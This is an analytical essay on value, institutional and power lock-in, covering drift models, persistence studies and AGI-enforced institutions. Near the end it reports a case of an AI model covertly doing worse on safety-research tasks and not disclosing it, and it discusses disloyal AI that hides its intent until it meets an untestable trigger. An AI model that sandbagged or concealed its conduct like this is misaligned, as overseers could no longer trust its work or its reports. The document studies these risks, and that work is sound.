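With no pull (*k* = 0), *x* never settles. Its spread grows with the square root of time, reaching 10 after 100 periods and 1,000 after a million, although the shocks are no larger than before. Smaller shocks would only delay the drift. Even if they shrank to a hundredth of their size, the spread would still reach 10 after a million periods. Removing 99 per cent of the disturbance would therefore not be enough for lock-in to last millions of years without some correction. A lack of alternatives would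 work differently, like a wall that kept *x* between −1 and 1 however large the shocks were.

So far the target has stayed still, but new technology can move it. Armies with firearms, for example, might gain more from drill than armies with swords did. Suppose the target rises by 1 every period. With *k* = 0.5, *x* soon trails it by about 2 and rises just as fast, so the selection that used to hold values in place now drives them upwards.

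| Shocks (*s*) | Pull (*k*) | Target | Typical distance of *x* from its starting point after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Fixed | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Fixed | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | Fixed | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Makes no difference | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Rises by 1 per period | 98 |

In this model, ending competition slows change in values while the target is moving fast and speeds it up once the target is still. If the target rose by only 0.1 per period, kingdoms with and without the pull of competition would end up about equally far from where they began. Technological maturity, which is supposed to help freeze values, would stop the target from moving. Competition's pull would therefore do the most to keep values stable just when a world government might have ended it.

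The formula applies one ratio, shocks to correction, to rulers, laws and creeds alike, so it might appeal to a defender of the single-phenomenon view. But the same event can raise the ratio for one of them and lower it for another. Hostile neighbours, for example, add to the shocks that threaten the ruling family and also strengthen the correction that keeps the creed stable.

Conformity stabilises a culture less than it seems to, because people who only copied one another would have no fixed standard to return to. Their differences would shrink while the average wandered, so a culture could be uniform and still keep changing. *The experimental evolution of human culture* reports an experiment that put 4,800 people into evolutionary simulations with a changing environment and varied what each person could learn about others. Some participants copied critically or adopted traits that were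 becoming more popular, and some were unexpectedly contrary. Fitness still fell significantly when the environment changed, and the many strong conformists made the losses worse. The experiment supports Hanson's view that people are poor at tracking a changing world, though a simulation is very different from the moral norms of a civilisation.

### Perfect copies and deliberate control

Drift needs a source of variation, such as imperfect copying. Children misunderstand their parents, and priests can't say exactly what their creed's founders would have thought about a new dilemma. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to remove much of this uncertainty, because an institution could store whole minds exactly and consult them. If imperfect copying were the only source of shocks, *s* would fall almost to zero and the missing pull would hardly matter.

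Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perfect storage does not guarantee stable values. Error correction prevents faults in stored data and in running programs, but not changes that result from running a program correctly. An AI official has to learn new facts and adjust its habits, and this could shift its goals if they are spread throughout its thinking, as people's seem to be. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change. An order to protect "the faithful", for example, becomes ambiguous once digital people profess the creed. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably control such drift, perhaps by having unchanged copies check the more experienced ones, but this would be another force added to keep values in place.

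In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson sees no reason for digital minds to drift less than we do if they inherit our mix of reluctance to change and admiration for activists. But he expects them to face much stronger selection, because people could make digital minds faster than the economy could grow. Without regulation, the minds' wages would soon fall to subsistence level, and poverty would again select against harmful norms. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that capitalism could end drift among AI systems if people neither shield them from the market nor force them to follow human culture. A reader replied that the obvious adaptation would be for AI systems to exclude humans altogether. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to preserve human values, because selection would keep AI values close to whatever helps AI systems spread.

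In an essay from the series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Hanson that people could instead use deliberate control to do what selection used to do. Suppose that, even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants' world seemed worthless to us, however carefully we thought about it. Carlsmith argues that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to control it more. Such control need not freeze present opinions, because it could allow changes that we would endorse on reflection.

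Hanson asks, aren't we glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them? Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad of the process that produced their values, and even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. He would ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after reflection. If Aristotle could be persuaded that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

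Control restores the pull, but the controllers have to choose its target. If their own aims wandered as freely as *x* did without a pull, everyone else's values would follow, and *x* would again end up about 10 from its starting point after 100 periods. Hanson also worries about MacAskill's proposals to limit competition, such as international norms to stop any country from becoming too populous. He guesses that bodies strong enough to enforce such limits would make values converge much faster than competition would. On his view, a measure meant to keep values open to change could instead fix them in place by concentrating power.

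### Does competition fix values or erode them?

Whether selection is worth keeping depends on what it selects for. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith begins with the worry that competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness. Some of the damage is waste, as in an arms race, that all the rivals would like to avoid and could in principle agree to stop. He is more concerned that some values might win because of their content.

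The opposing view is the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that good values carry no inherent disadvantage, because those who hold them can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. An agent that wants happiness and one that wants paperclips would gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they used them, so competition would not affect values.

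Carlsmith's counterexample is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Someone with other plans for the galaxy could not do the same without destroying what they wanted, and could not negotiate a halt, because locusts want to burn resources. David Duvenaud argues in an interview with Wiblin that aligned AI would not solve the wider problem, since ordinary competition would lead to a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI served them perfectly.

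In another of Carlsmith's examples, agents that do not care whether their successors share their values avoid the work of making sure. A king who tests every governor's faith, for instance, will expand more slowly than a neighbour who sends out anyone willing to go. Competition could therefore favour agents that are indifferent to changes in values over those whose checks keep values fixed.

Carlsmith admits that he chose the locusts' values to make the problem hard, and that such agents may never arise. Competition also might not have a single winner. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If each of three value systems could defeat one of the others and lose to the third, the advantage would keep shifting between them, and competition could cause change forever, even after technology had stopped advancing.

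The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a more hopeful account in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025). Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others, partly because rivals gain by specialising against any species that becomes common. Millidge thinks competition also produced kindness and anger at cheats, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight alone. Like Hanson, he expects slack (freedom from competitive pressure) to produce drift, mostly towards things we would not value.

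Millidge's argument depends on how power is distributed. He expects cooperative values to evolve where many agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. An AI more powerful than all the others combined would have no need to cooperate. Locking in its power would remove the pressure that favored cooperation, so any kindness it had would depend on its original design and on whatever kept that design from drifting.

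Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least from locusts. He is alarmed by the possible measures, which include bans on creating certain kinds of agents and enforced limits on reproduction, space settlement and technological progress. He is unsure whether anyone could foresee and control enough to make them work, and fears they could bring tyranny or stagnation. A government strong enough to enforce them would be very hard to remove, and would have no rivals to punish it if its values drifted.

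## What history shows: values, institutions and rulers outlasting one another

If lock-in is one phenomenon, values, institutions and rulers should tend to last and fall together. Economists have gathered much of the evidence on this while studying how far back the causes of today's wealth and attitudes go. They have traced families and places through wars, revolutions and changes of regime. Many of their results are striking, and some are probably wrong.

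### Elite families in communist China

Few governments have tried as hard as China's Communists to destroy an old elite. They took the landlords' land around 1950 and gave it to poorer villagers, and the Cultural Revolution later disrupted the schooling that might have helped educated families recover. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror, Yang, You and Zeng, 2020) traces these families through archives, censuses and household surveys. The revolutions made people more equal in the short run, but the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16 per cent more than people from other households and have spent over 11 per cent more years in school. Alesina and colleagues attribute the recovery to skills and values that parents taught at home, and to family ties that survived the revolutions.

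The rulers, the laws and the official ideology all changed within a few years, but the families regained a modest social advantage. The landlords' grandchildren earn more than their neighbours but do not govern them. As evidence about power lock-in, the case shows a ruling class that lost power for good but kept much of what had helped it to prosper.

China selected its imperial officials by exam until 1905. Areas where more candidates passed at the highest level still have better-educated people today, despite the civil war and communist takeover that followed. Voth's survey *Persistence* (2020) describes this finding by Kung and colleagues.

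### German towns from the Black Death to the 1930s

The best-known study of values outlasting regimes is about antisemitism. When plague reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth asked whether the same towns were more antisemitic nearly 600 years later. They found 325 towns that had Jewish communities in both periods and clear records of what happened during the plague. Of these, 235 (72 per cent) had a pogrom at that time.

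In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in those 235 towns as in the other 90. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. Voigtländer and Voth prefer the 1928 election to later ones because the party toned down its antisemitism afterwards and attracted protest voters. People in the pogrom towns also wrote more letters to *Der Stürmer*, the most antisemitic Nazi newspaper. Attacks on synagogues in 1938 were more common there, and the authorities deported a larger share of the Jewish population.

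Towns close together often differed. Townspeople attacked Jews in Göppingen but not in nearby Kirchheim, and in Reutlingen but not in Tübingen. Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so in many places the hatred seems to have survived when no Jews lived there. Meanwhile the Holy Roman Empire ended, the French occupied much of the country, and an emperor and then a republic governed a united Germany.

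The effect was small in absolute terms. The Nazis won only 3.6 per cent of the vote in these towns in 1928, so a ratio of 1.5 means roughly 4 per cent in towns with pogroms against 2.6 per cent in those without. The great majority of voters in pogrom towns chose another party. A difference between towns had lasted, but whole populations had not held one belief for six centuries.

It is also unclear how the difference could have lasted. A German study by Dohmen and colleagues, which Voth discusses, found that parents' attitudes to risk and trust explain only 7 to 11 per cent of the variation in their children's, a correlation of about 0.3. If antisemitism passed down in the same way and by no other route, the correlation would fall below 0.01 after four generations, and 600 years is more than twenty generations. But children also learn from neighbours, teachers and priests, so a town can keep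 a view that no single family reliably passes on, as long as few strangers arrive with other views.

Most of the towns were small, and marriages between them were fairly rare. The exceptions fit this explanation. The link between medieval and modern antisemitism was weaker in cities of the Hanseatic League, a network of northern trading towns, in southern cities that were open to trade, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Elsewhere, public customs may have helped antisemitism persist. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf, for example, celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jews every year until 1968.

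Such customs make it hard to tell whether people have always held a belief or somebody has revived it. Voth describes a study by Ochsner and Roesel of Austrian towns that suffered in the Turkish campaigns against Vienna in 1529 and 1683. Through the twentieth century these towns were no more right-wing than others. That changed after 2005, when the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkey's possible membership of the European Union and gained more support there than elsewhere. Local institutions such as street names and coats of arms had preserved the memory of the invasions while hostility was mostly absent, and politicians made use of them. A researcher who compared only the sieges with recent votes would have wrongly concluded that the hostility had lasted for over 300 years.

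### Germans after reunification

In East Germany the order is reversed, because the institution that vanished may first have changed people's values. The communist state, which lasted until 1990, intervened heavily and redistributed a great deal. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln, 2005) compared East and West Germans after reunification and found that East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and state intervention, even after allowing for their economic interests. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism for longest. East Germans' views were moving towards those of West Germans, at a rate that would close the gap in one to two generations.

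That estimate now looks optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that the gap was still there 27 years after reunification and was closing significantly more slowly than at first. There are signs that parents have passed the difference on even to Germans born after 1990.

Voth objects that the two regions were never alike. Before 1945, people in the east already went to church less and voted Communist more, and more women there worked. Communist rule may have preserved or enlarged an old difference instead of creating a new one. The gap is larger among older people, but this doesn't settle the cause. It could be because they lived under communism for longer, or because they were closer in time to the Germany that existed before it.

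On either account, values outlasted institutions. The accounts differ on whether the institutions had produced those values. Someone who thinks institutions govern values and power would need to show that they had.

The East German collapse also helps explain why values, institutions and rulers can seem to fall together. Within a year the ruling party lost power, the state ceased to exist and its ideology lost all official standing, but people's beliefs changed over decades. The same gap between official ideology and popular belief could make the fall of the Nazi dictatorship in 1945 look like a more complete change of values than it was.

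### Twelve years, nineteen years, two thousand years

In the data Anders Sandberg used to study ageing dictators, authoritarian leaders hold power for about a dozen years on average. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), put the life expectancy of national constitutions since 1789 at 19 years. Islam has lasted for 1,400 years, Christianity for about 2,000, and Buddhism for longer still. These different lifespans do not prove that rulers, constitutions and religions end for different reasons.

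The figures do not measure the same thing, however:

| | Typical life | What counts as the end | Which cases the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian leader | About 12 years | The leader loses power or dies | Failures and successes |
| National constitution | 19 years | A new constitution replaces it | Failures and successes |
| Major religion | Over 1,000 years so far | Nobody follows it any more | Only the successes |

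Most new religions attract few followers and soon disappear, so they never count as major. Comparing major religions with the average constitution therefore exaggerates how much longer religions last. The two are also counted differently. A country's rewritten constitution counts as a new one, while Christianity counts as the same religion before and after the Reformation. Counting every deep change of doctrine as a new religion would give religions a much shorter lifespan.

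Even a fair comparison would not show that the causes were different. Suppose that an upheaval, such as an invasion or a revolution, strikes the imaginary kingdom in one year out of ten, and that nothing else ever changes anything. Each upheaval has an 80 per cent chance of removing the ruler, a 50 per cent chance of ending the constitution and a 1 per cent chance of destroying the creed. Rulers will then last 12.5 years on average, constitutions 20 years and creeds 1,000. The same upheavals end all three, and only their chances of surviving one differ.

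The timing of falls is much more informative than average lifespans. In this example, the ruler and the constitution fall in the same year about once every 25 years. If they had separate causes but the same average lifespans, they would fall together only by coincidence, about once every 250 years. Two countries could therefore have the same averages even if joint falls were ten times as common in one as in the other.

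Rulers and constitutions seem to fall for some of the same reasons, especially wars and revolutions, but either can end without the other. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791, many of which fell along with a king, an emperor or a republic's leaders, while Catholicism remained the largest religion throughout. Mexico's constitution of 1917 is still in force, although the party that ruled under it for 71 years lost the presidency in 2000. When a leader dies in office, the regime usually survives.

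Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that how long a constitution lasts depends on its design as well as the shocks it faces. Constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend, when more groups had a part in them, and when they go into more detail. An old constitution may have survived because politicians could keep changing it, so survival is not necessarily a sign of rigidity.

### Why kings named their eldest sons

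The best historical evidence of an institution and a ruler lasting together comes from European monarchies. If a king had no agreed heir, his nobles did not know whom they would serve next, so they had reason to join a likely successor early, perhaps before the king died. But if he named a powerful brother as his heir, the brother had a reason to seize the throne without waiting for him to die.

Primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, dealt with both dangers. The nobles knew who came next and could expect their privileges to continue under him. The heir was usually much younger than the king, so he could wait for the throne. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tests this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. In states with primogeniture, rivals deposed fewer monarchs than in states where nobles elected the king or the crown passed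 in some other way.

Some of the safety may have come before the rule, since a king who was already secure would have found it easier to impose a rule in favour of his own son. A dynasty could also last without the rule. The Ottoman family reigned for some six centuries, for much of that time without a fixed heir, and its princes often fought or killed one another for the throne. Individual sultans were not safe, however, and their own soldiers deposed several of them.

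If Kokkonen and Sundell are right, primogeniture protected the ruler, and each king who inherited under it made the next inheritance more certain. That makes the institution and the king's power a good example of what Bisin and Verdier call complements. Beliefs probably helped too, because the rule worked better if people thought the eldest son had a right to the crown.

None of this requires a common cause. The rule and the ruling family lasted together because one supported the other. When revolutionaries abolished the French monarchy in 1792, the family lost its power and the rule of succession lost its force at the same time, which a defender of the single-phenomenon view could cite in reply. But the rule had mattered because it dealt with a problem that creeds do not have, since no faith faces a crisis each time a believer dies.

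### How random noise can look like history

Much of the research on persistence compares places, which can easily mislead. Neighbouring towns resemble one another in many ways, so a hundred towns in five regions may provide little more information than five towns would, but a standard statistical test treats them as a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Broad geographic trends can also mislead. So much in Italy changes from north to south that two facts about Italian towns will often appear related even when neither affects the other.

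In *The standard errors of persistence*, the economist Morgan Kelly (2019) showed how serious this is by generating random maps in which nearby places have similar numbers. One map could stand for deaths in the Thirty Years' War and another for attitudes to immigrants today. A standard test will often report a strong relationship between the two maps even though they are unrelated.

For a later version, *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly 2024), Kelly and the econometrician Timothy Conley scattered 250 imaginary towns over such maps and calculated the *t* statistic, which is the size of an apparent effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Researchers usually take a value above about 2 as evidence of a real effect, because chance should produce one only 5 per cent of the time. On these maps, chance produced one 38 per cent of the time. A value of 3.8,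 which should turn up by chance about once in 10,000 tries, turned up once in ten.

In 2019 Kelly tested 28 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable in each with random maps and counting how often the maps explained the present better. Random maps outperformed some variables more than a third of the time, even though those variables had seemed significant at the one-in-a-million level. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020) then added basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the effects typically shrank by more than half.

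Voth, whose work on the pogroms was among Kelly's targets, replied that the test was unfair. Kelly had used the first result in each paper, usually a comparison without controls. In one of the 28 studies, Becker and Woessmann found that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were more literate. Noise outperformed that first result 56 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the time when Voth reran the test with the paper's full set of controls, including separate adjustments for 35 districts. Kelly had also tested only one of the five measures of antisemitism in the pogrom study, the Nazi vote. For attacks on synagogues, another of the measures, noise outperformed the result only 2 per cent of the time.

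These were good replies to the 2019 version. Conley and Kelly answered the main one by choosing results with full controls from 30 studies. Their method first removes smooth geographical patterns, then divides the map into a few large regions, usually four, and treats only the regions as independent. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The table gives the *p*-value (the probability of a pattern at least as strong as the one found if there were no real effect) for those two results and five others.

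| Claim | *p*-value with the original method | *p*-value with Conley and Kelly's method |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish towns where the Inquisition was more active are poorer today | Below 0.001 | 0.03 |
| People are more trusting where folk tales punish tricksters | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| German towns with plague pogroms voted more for the Nazis in 1928 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Protestant counties in Prussia were more literate | Below 0.001 | 0.12 |
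| Peruvian households are poorer where Spain imposed forced mining labour | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| South Americans are more literate near former Jesuit missions | 0.024 | 0.51 |
| Africans trust their neighbours less where slavers took more people | Below 0.001 | 0.58 |

The two surviving results are also open to doubt. Conley and Kelly used a second method, which estimates the effect separately in each region and checks whether the regions agree. The Inquisition and pogrom results failed this test, and there were too few observations to run it on the folk tales with full controls. In about two thirds of the studies that allowed a simpler version of the comparison, at least one region showed an effect in the opposite direction to the overall effect.

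The past may have had an effect even where a study fails the test. A method that treats a whole country as four observations will miss many real effects, and Conley and Kelly accept that their margins of error may be wider than necessary. They write of history's influence that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Voth's objection to the choice of outcome still holds, because Conley and Kelly tested the pogroms only against the Nazi vote. But the five measures of antisemitism come from the same towns, so if the medieval pogroms happened to follow a regional pattern that mattered in the 1930s for other reasons, all five could mislead in the same way.

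The two sides have since moved closer on method, though not on results, and defenders of persistence research now supply some of the tools for checking it. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) provides software that detects and corrects an extreme form of the problem, in which the resemblance between places persists so strongly across a map that ordinary tests become unreliable.

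Better statistics cannot recover the studies that nobody published, and published work seldom covers traits that faded. Voth gives witch-hunts as an example. Regions that persecuted more witches might plausibly still be less equal for women, by much the same reasoning as for the pogroms. Voth knows of no paper that claims this, and suspects that researchers have looked and found nothing.

The findings about China and East Germany hold up better than most. The Chinese study compares families, so resemblance between neighbouring places threatens it much less. In Germany the difference between east and west is well documented, and only its origin is in dispute. No statistical correction can resolve that dispute, because there was only one border and one communist half. The pogrom result is suggestive, and it is more believable because it compares neighbouring towns rather than distant regions.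 The findings on Jesuit missions and the slave trade are much too uncertain to support any conclusion about lock-in. So is the finding on mining labour in Peru, which Bisin and Verdier used as possible evidence that culture and institutions reinforce each other.

The better evidence rules out the simplest version of the single-phenomenon view, in which values, institutions and rulers rise and fall together. Family advantages and political attitudes have outlasted the regimes around them by decades at least. The evidence doesn't rule out a more careful version, in which all three would stop changing if every force for change disappeared, because nobody has ever observed those conditions.

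### From centuries to millions of years

Even the longest-lived religions are weak evidence about lock-in on the scale most writers have in mind. If a religion has a 0.15 per cent chance of dying out each year, its expected life is about 670 years, but it has a 5 per cent chance of lasting 2,000. The survival of one religion, such as Christianity, for 2,000 years therefore cannot rule out, at the usual level of confidence, an annual risk that would end most religions much sooner. Christianity is also a biased example, since people study it because it lasted.

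Showing with the same confidence that religions have an expected life of a million years would require about three million years of observation without a failure, equivalent to 600 independent religions all surviving from the invention of writing to the present. The real record is nothing like this, since most of the gods of the ancient world have no worshippers left.

More historical cases would not close the gap, because past conditions differ from the future ones at issue. Finnveden and colleagues question whether past instability is a guide to the future, and their doubts apply to past persistence too. Every creed and dynasty on record lasted while people aged, neighbours invaded and inventions spread. Some may have lasted because of those pressures, as Hanson believes useful norms do, and might drift without them.

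The German trading cities are perhaps the closest we have to a hint of what would happen. Old hatreds faded faster where more strangers came and went, which suggests that a society closed to newcomers might keep its values longer. But even the most isolated of the 325 towns had some trade, some migration and a succession of foreign armies, so Voigtländer and Voth could only compare towns with more contact to towns with less.

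## Whether advanced AI joins what used to be separate

In every historical case, people did the work of preserving values, institutions and power. A king needed priests to teach his creed, judges to apply his laws and soldiers to enforce them, and any of these groups could fail him while the others stayed loyal. That may be why values, institutions and rulers have so often ended at different times. If AI systems took over all this work and all pursued the same goal, the three might last or fail together, despite this history.

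The best material for this argument is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, which describes an institution whose essential work is all done by AI systems that pursue its founding goals. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such an institution is feasible and mostly leaves aside how likely anyone is to build one. It doesn't address whether lock-in is one phenomenon, but the design is relevant because the same software would hold the institution's creed, apply its constitution and determine whom its army obeys.

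### One mind in place of priests, judges and generals

Suppose the imaginary kingdom's founders want their creed to govern for ever. They could write it down, but a text leaves out most of what its authors thought. Nobody can find out, for example, what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology. The founders could instead store a mind that answers such questions for them. It might be a whole-brain emulation, which is a detailed computer copy of a founder's brain, or a new AI system that has discussed odd cases with the founders until it can judge new ones much as they would.

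Next they copy the mind and protect the copies from errors. The majority voting that keeps stored data intact can also protect a mind while it is running. Engineers split its computation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common result. The repetition needed per step grows slowly with the length of the computation, so a computation of a trillion steps needs only about twice as much per step as one of a million. Majority voting fails if one event damages every copy at once, so the copies have to be far apart. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

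The founders staff the kingdom with AI systems that share the stored mind's goal. These systems collect taxes, run power stations, police the streets and make up the army, so the kingdom no longer depends on people who might strike, desert or take a bribe. Human officials also want other things, such as status or survival, but designers might be able to build AI systems that care about little except the goal.

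AI officials' goals might drift as they learn on the job, so in a hard case they start up the stored mind in its original state, brief it and ask for a ruling. The briefing could sway the answer, so they start several copies, give each the facts in a different order and let them argue. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means.

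Last, the kingdom suppresses its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so this part of the argument covers only how it keeps power. The kingdom could build far more loyal AI systems than it has human subjects and assign one to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, and they expect AI to make computing much cheaper. They doubt that the kingdom would need to do more than watch for dangerous weapons and attempts to escape into space. It could probably let subjects say what they liked, since it would need nothing from them. They are least sure about hacking, which might do worldwide damage in a very centralised world.

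By this stage the creed and the constitution are hard to tell apart. In the old kingdom, a priest taught the creed, a judge decided what the law required, and a general decided whether to obey the judge. At every handover, someone had a chance to change things. In the new kingdom, the stored mind holds the beliefs, its rulings are the law, and the army consists of systems that carry out those rulings.

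The argument for three separate phenomena assumed that values, institutions and power have different carriers. That assumption is weaker for an AGI-based institution, because software would hold its values and rules and control its weapons. Copying and checking that software would preserve all three, and a corrupted goal could end all three. Some slow kinds of change would also no longer be possible. For example, court priests could not reinterpret an old doctrine to suit a new king, because anyone could ask the founders what they had meant.

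### The least certain steps do the joining

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are somewhat less certain that AI systems will have the goals their builders intend, and that they will keep them for millions of years.

The faithfulness of the AI systems matters more for the merger than for stability in general, because storage and defence don't connect values to power. Rulers could ignore a perfectly preserved creed, and an unbeatable army could serve anyone. Only faithful AI systems make the army serve the creed. If the systems were unfaithful, the kingdom might end up with an intact record of its founders' values and a permanent ruler that disregarded them. Finnveden and colleagues think roughly this would follow from a failure to solve alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals we intend). In that case, they expect misaligned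 AI systems to rule, rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

There are reasons to think AI could be aligned with the founders' values. The founders would need only AI systems of about human ability, which should be easier to align than superhuman ones. A dominant kingdom could ban competing systems, so it could tolerate its own being slow and expensive to check. The match with the founders' values needn't be perfect either, since a founder might well prefer an AI system that mostly shares those values to a long line of descendants who each inherit them imperfectly. But AI systems can't yet be relied on to carry out their tasks faithfully. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as AI capabilities research, and did not disclose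 this.

Keeping goals fixed also requires a way to tell drift from learning. Suppose a copy of a founder's mind wakes after a thousand years, learns that digital people now exist, and rules that the creed protects them. It may have drifted, or it may have applied the creed correctly to a new fact. Finnveden and colleagues propose checking whether the ruling plainly contradicts what the founders said, and whether the answer depends on the order in which the copies heard the arguments. They also propose giving a less informed copy a fair summary, to see if it objects that the ruling breaks a rule it never wanted broken. If the copies could not settle a dispute, a cautious institution could choose a safe but second-rate option and keep its systems away from the subject.

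Tests of loyalty could also miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it sees something its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. The kingdom could supervise any system that met such an unprecedented input, or inspect the system's internal computations for signs of what it intended. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution willing to fund the work could more likely than not develop AI transparent enough for such inspection to work well.

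They cannot rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by giving up all growth and new technology. Stability for a trillion years would require space travel and might involve meeting aliens. They think there is at least a 20 per cent chance that this is feasible, and more than a 50 per cent chance if they ignore aliens.

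A looser merger might happen without any founder. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, builds on the account by Kulveit and colleagues of people losing influence without anyone planning it. In Sahoo's version, governments chase visible crises, hand decisions to fast AI systems, and lose the staff who could have questioned those decisions. The values the systems first learned then persist because nobody is left to contest them. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern passes a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. The simulation assumes that each loss worsens the others, so its results aren't evidence that this happens. Even in this account, formal institutions and power separate, since elections continue after the real decisions have moved elsewhere.

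### What the founders choose to enforce

Even an AGI-based institution that worked perfectly would not have to lock in everything. Finnveden and colleagues give four examples of goals that such an institution could preserve, and each would lock in something different.

| Goal | Values | Institutions | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure that people revere a particular religion | Outward reverence is permanent, though sincere belief may not be | Only the rules that protect the religion are permanent | Nobody hostile to the religion can govern |
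| Do what a particular group would have wanted | They are as fixed or as changeable as the group's wishes | The group can keep or replace any law | The group, or its stored minds, always has the final say |
| Make all major decisions democratically | Voters can change them | Elections are permanent | Governments come and go |
| Ban certain weapons of mass destruction | They stay open | One ban is permanent | It can change hands, but not by means of those weapons |

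In every row, some AI system keeps enough force to stop anyone from removing it. Power in that minimal sense always locks in, which fits the argument from 80,000 Hours that whoever sets the goals of AI systems shapes the rest. But an AI system that nobody can remove doesn't have to rule. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. Such an institution would fix the voting procedure and leave voters free to replace their rulers and their values.

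Advanced AI would therefore make it possible, but not necessary, to lock in values, institutions and power together. An AI army could protect elections for ever without locking in anything else, which no human army has been precise enough to do. But a general strong enough to protect elections for ever would also be strong enough to cancel them, and only his values would stop him. The same is true of an AI army, so locking in elections alone depends on alignment just as much as locking in everything does.

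### Twenty-five people and an open future

A ruler with a loyal AI army could hold power permanently while keeping an open mind. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this case when they describe institutions that are stable against everything except certain people's decisions. For example, one of those people might be a queen whom nobody could depose, but who could convert to another faith, restore parliament or abdicate.

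This is why MacAskill doesn't think a world dictatorship would guarantee one particular future, though he is confident it would have a lasting effect on the future.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus 2026), which appeared in Forethought's newsletter and on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. Most of that probability comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company are less likely, at about 8 per cent in total, mainly because the company's own government could see the attempt coming and has the means to stop it.

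The estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 60 per cent chance of both would get about 14 per cent from these routes, plus the chance of the same outcome occurring without both conditions being met. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges. It is better evidence of which routes worry a careful forecaster than of the exact size of the risk.

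Even if we knew how likely a few people were to gain control, we would not know which values would prevail. Two dozen rulers could share the same beliefs or hate one another's, and they could spend a century reflecting on morality or taking revenge. The main routes to control could also affect institutions differently. A president who worked with a company might keep the constitution for show, while a victorious autocracy might impose its own system everywhere.

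Fewer rulers would probably still mean fewer values, as the power-first view predicts. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* weighs the benefits of variety among those in power, such as deals between people with different moral views, against the risk of conflict. It puts the ideal number of powerholders at roughly 10,000 to a million, assuming that they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. A group of fewer than 25 rulers would be less than 1/400 of even the lower figure. But a narrower range of values would not determine which of them wins.

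Power could also change hands much faster than values change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) treats power concentration and value lock-in as separate challenges of a period in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. People would not speed up to match, so they would have about a tenth as much time to adjust to each advance. Even without advanced AI, attitudes in East Germany outlasted the ruling party by decades. If AI shortened the struggle for power to months, values could lag even further behind changes of power before any stable institution closed the gap.

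### Treaties that nobody can break

Now suppose two kingdoms have opposite creeds and equally strong armies. Each would accept a lasting peace, but neither trusts the other to keep it. AI might solve this without changing anyone's mind. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems around a compromise and give those systems the weapons to enforce it.

MacAskill describes how two countries might do this. Each would build its military and police AI to obey the treaty and verify that the other had done the same. Verification would require much better interpretability, the ability to work out from an AI system's internals what it is trying to do. Both countries could gain, even if neither liked the other's values or accepted its ruler, because war and economic conflict destroy resources that they could otherwise divide.

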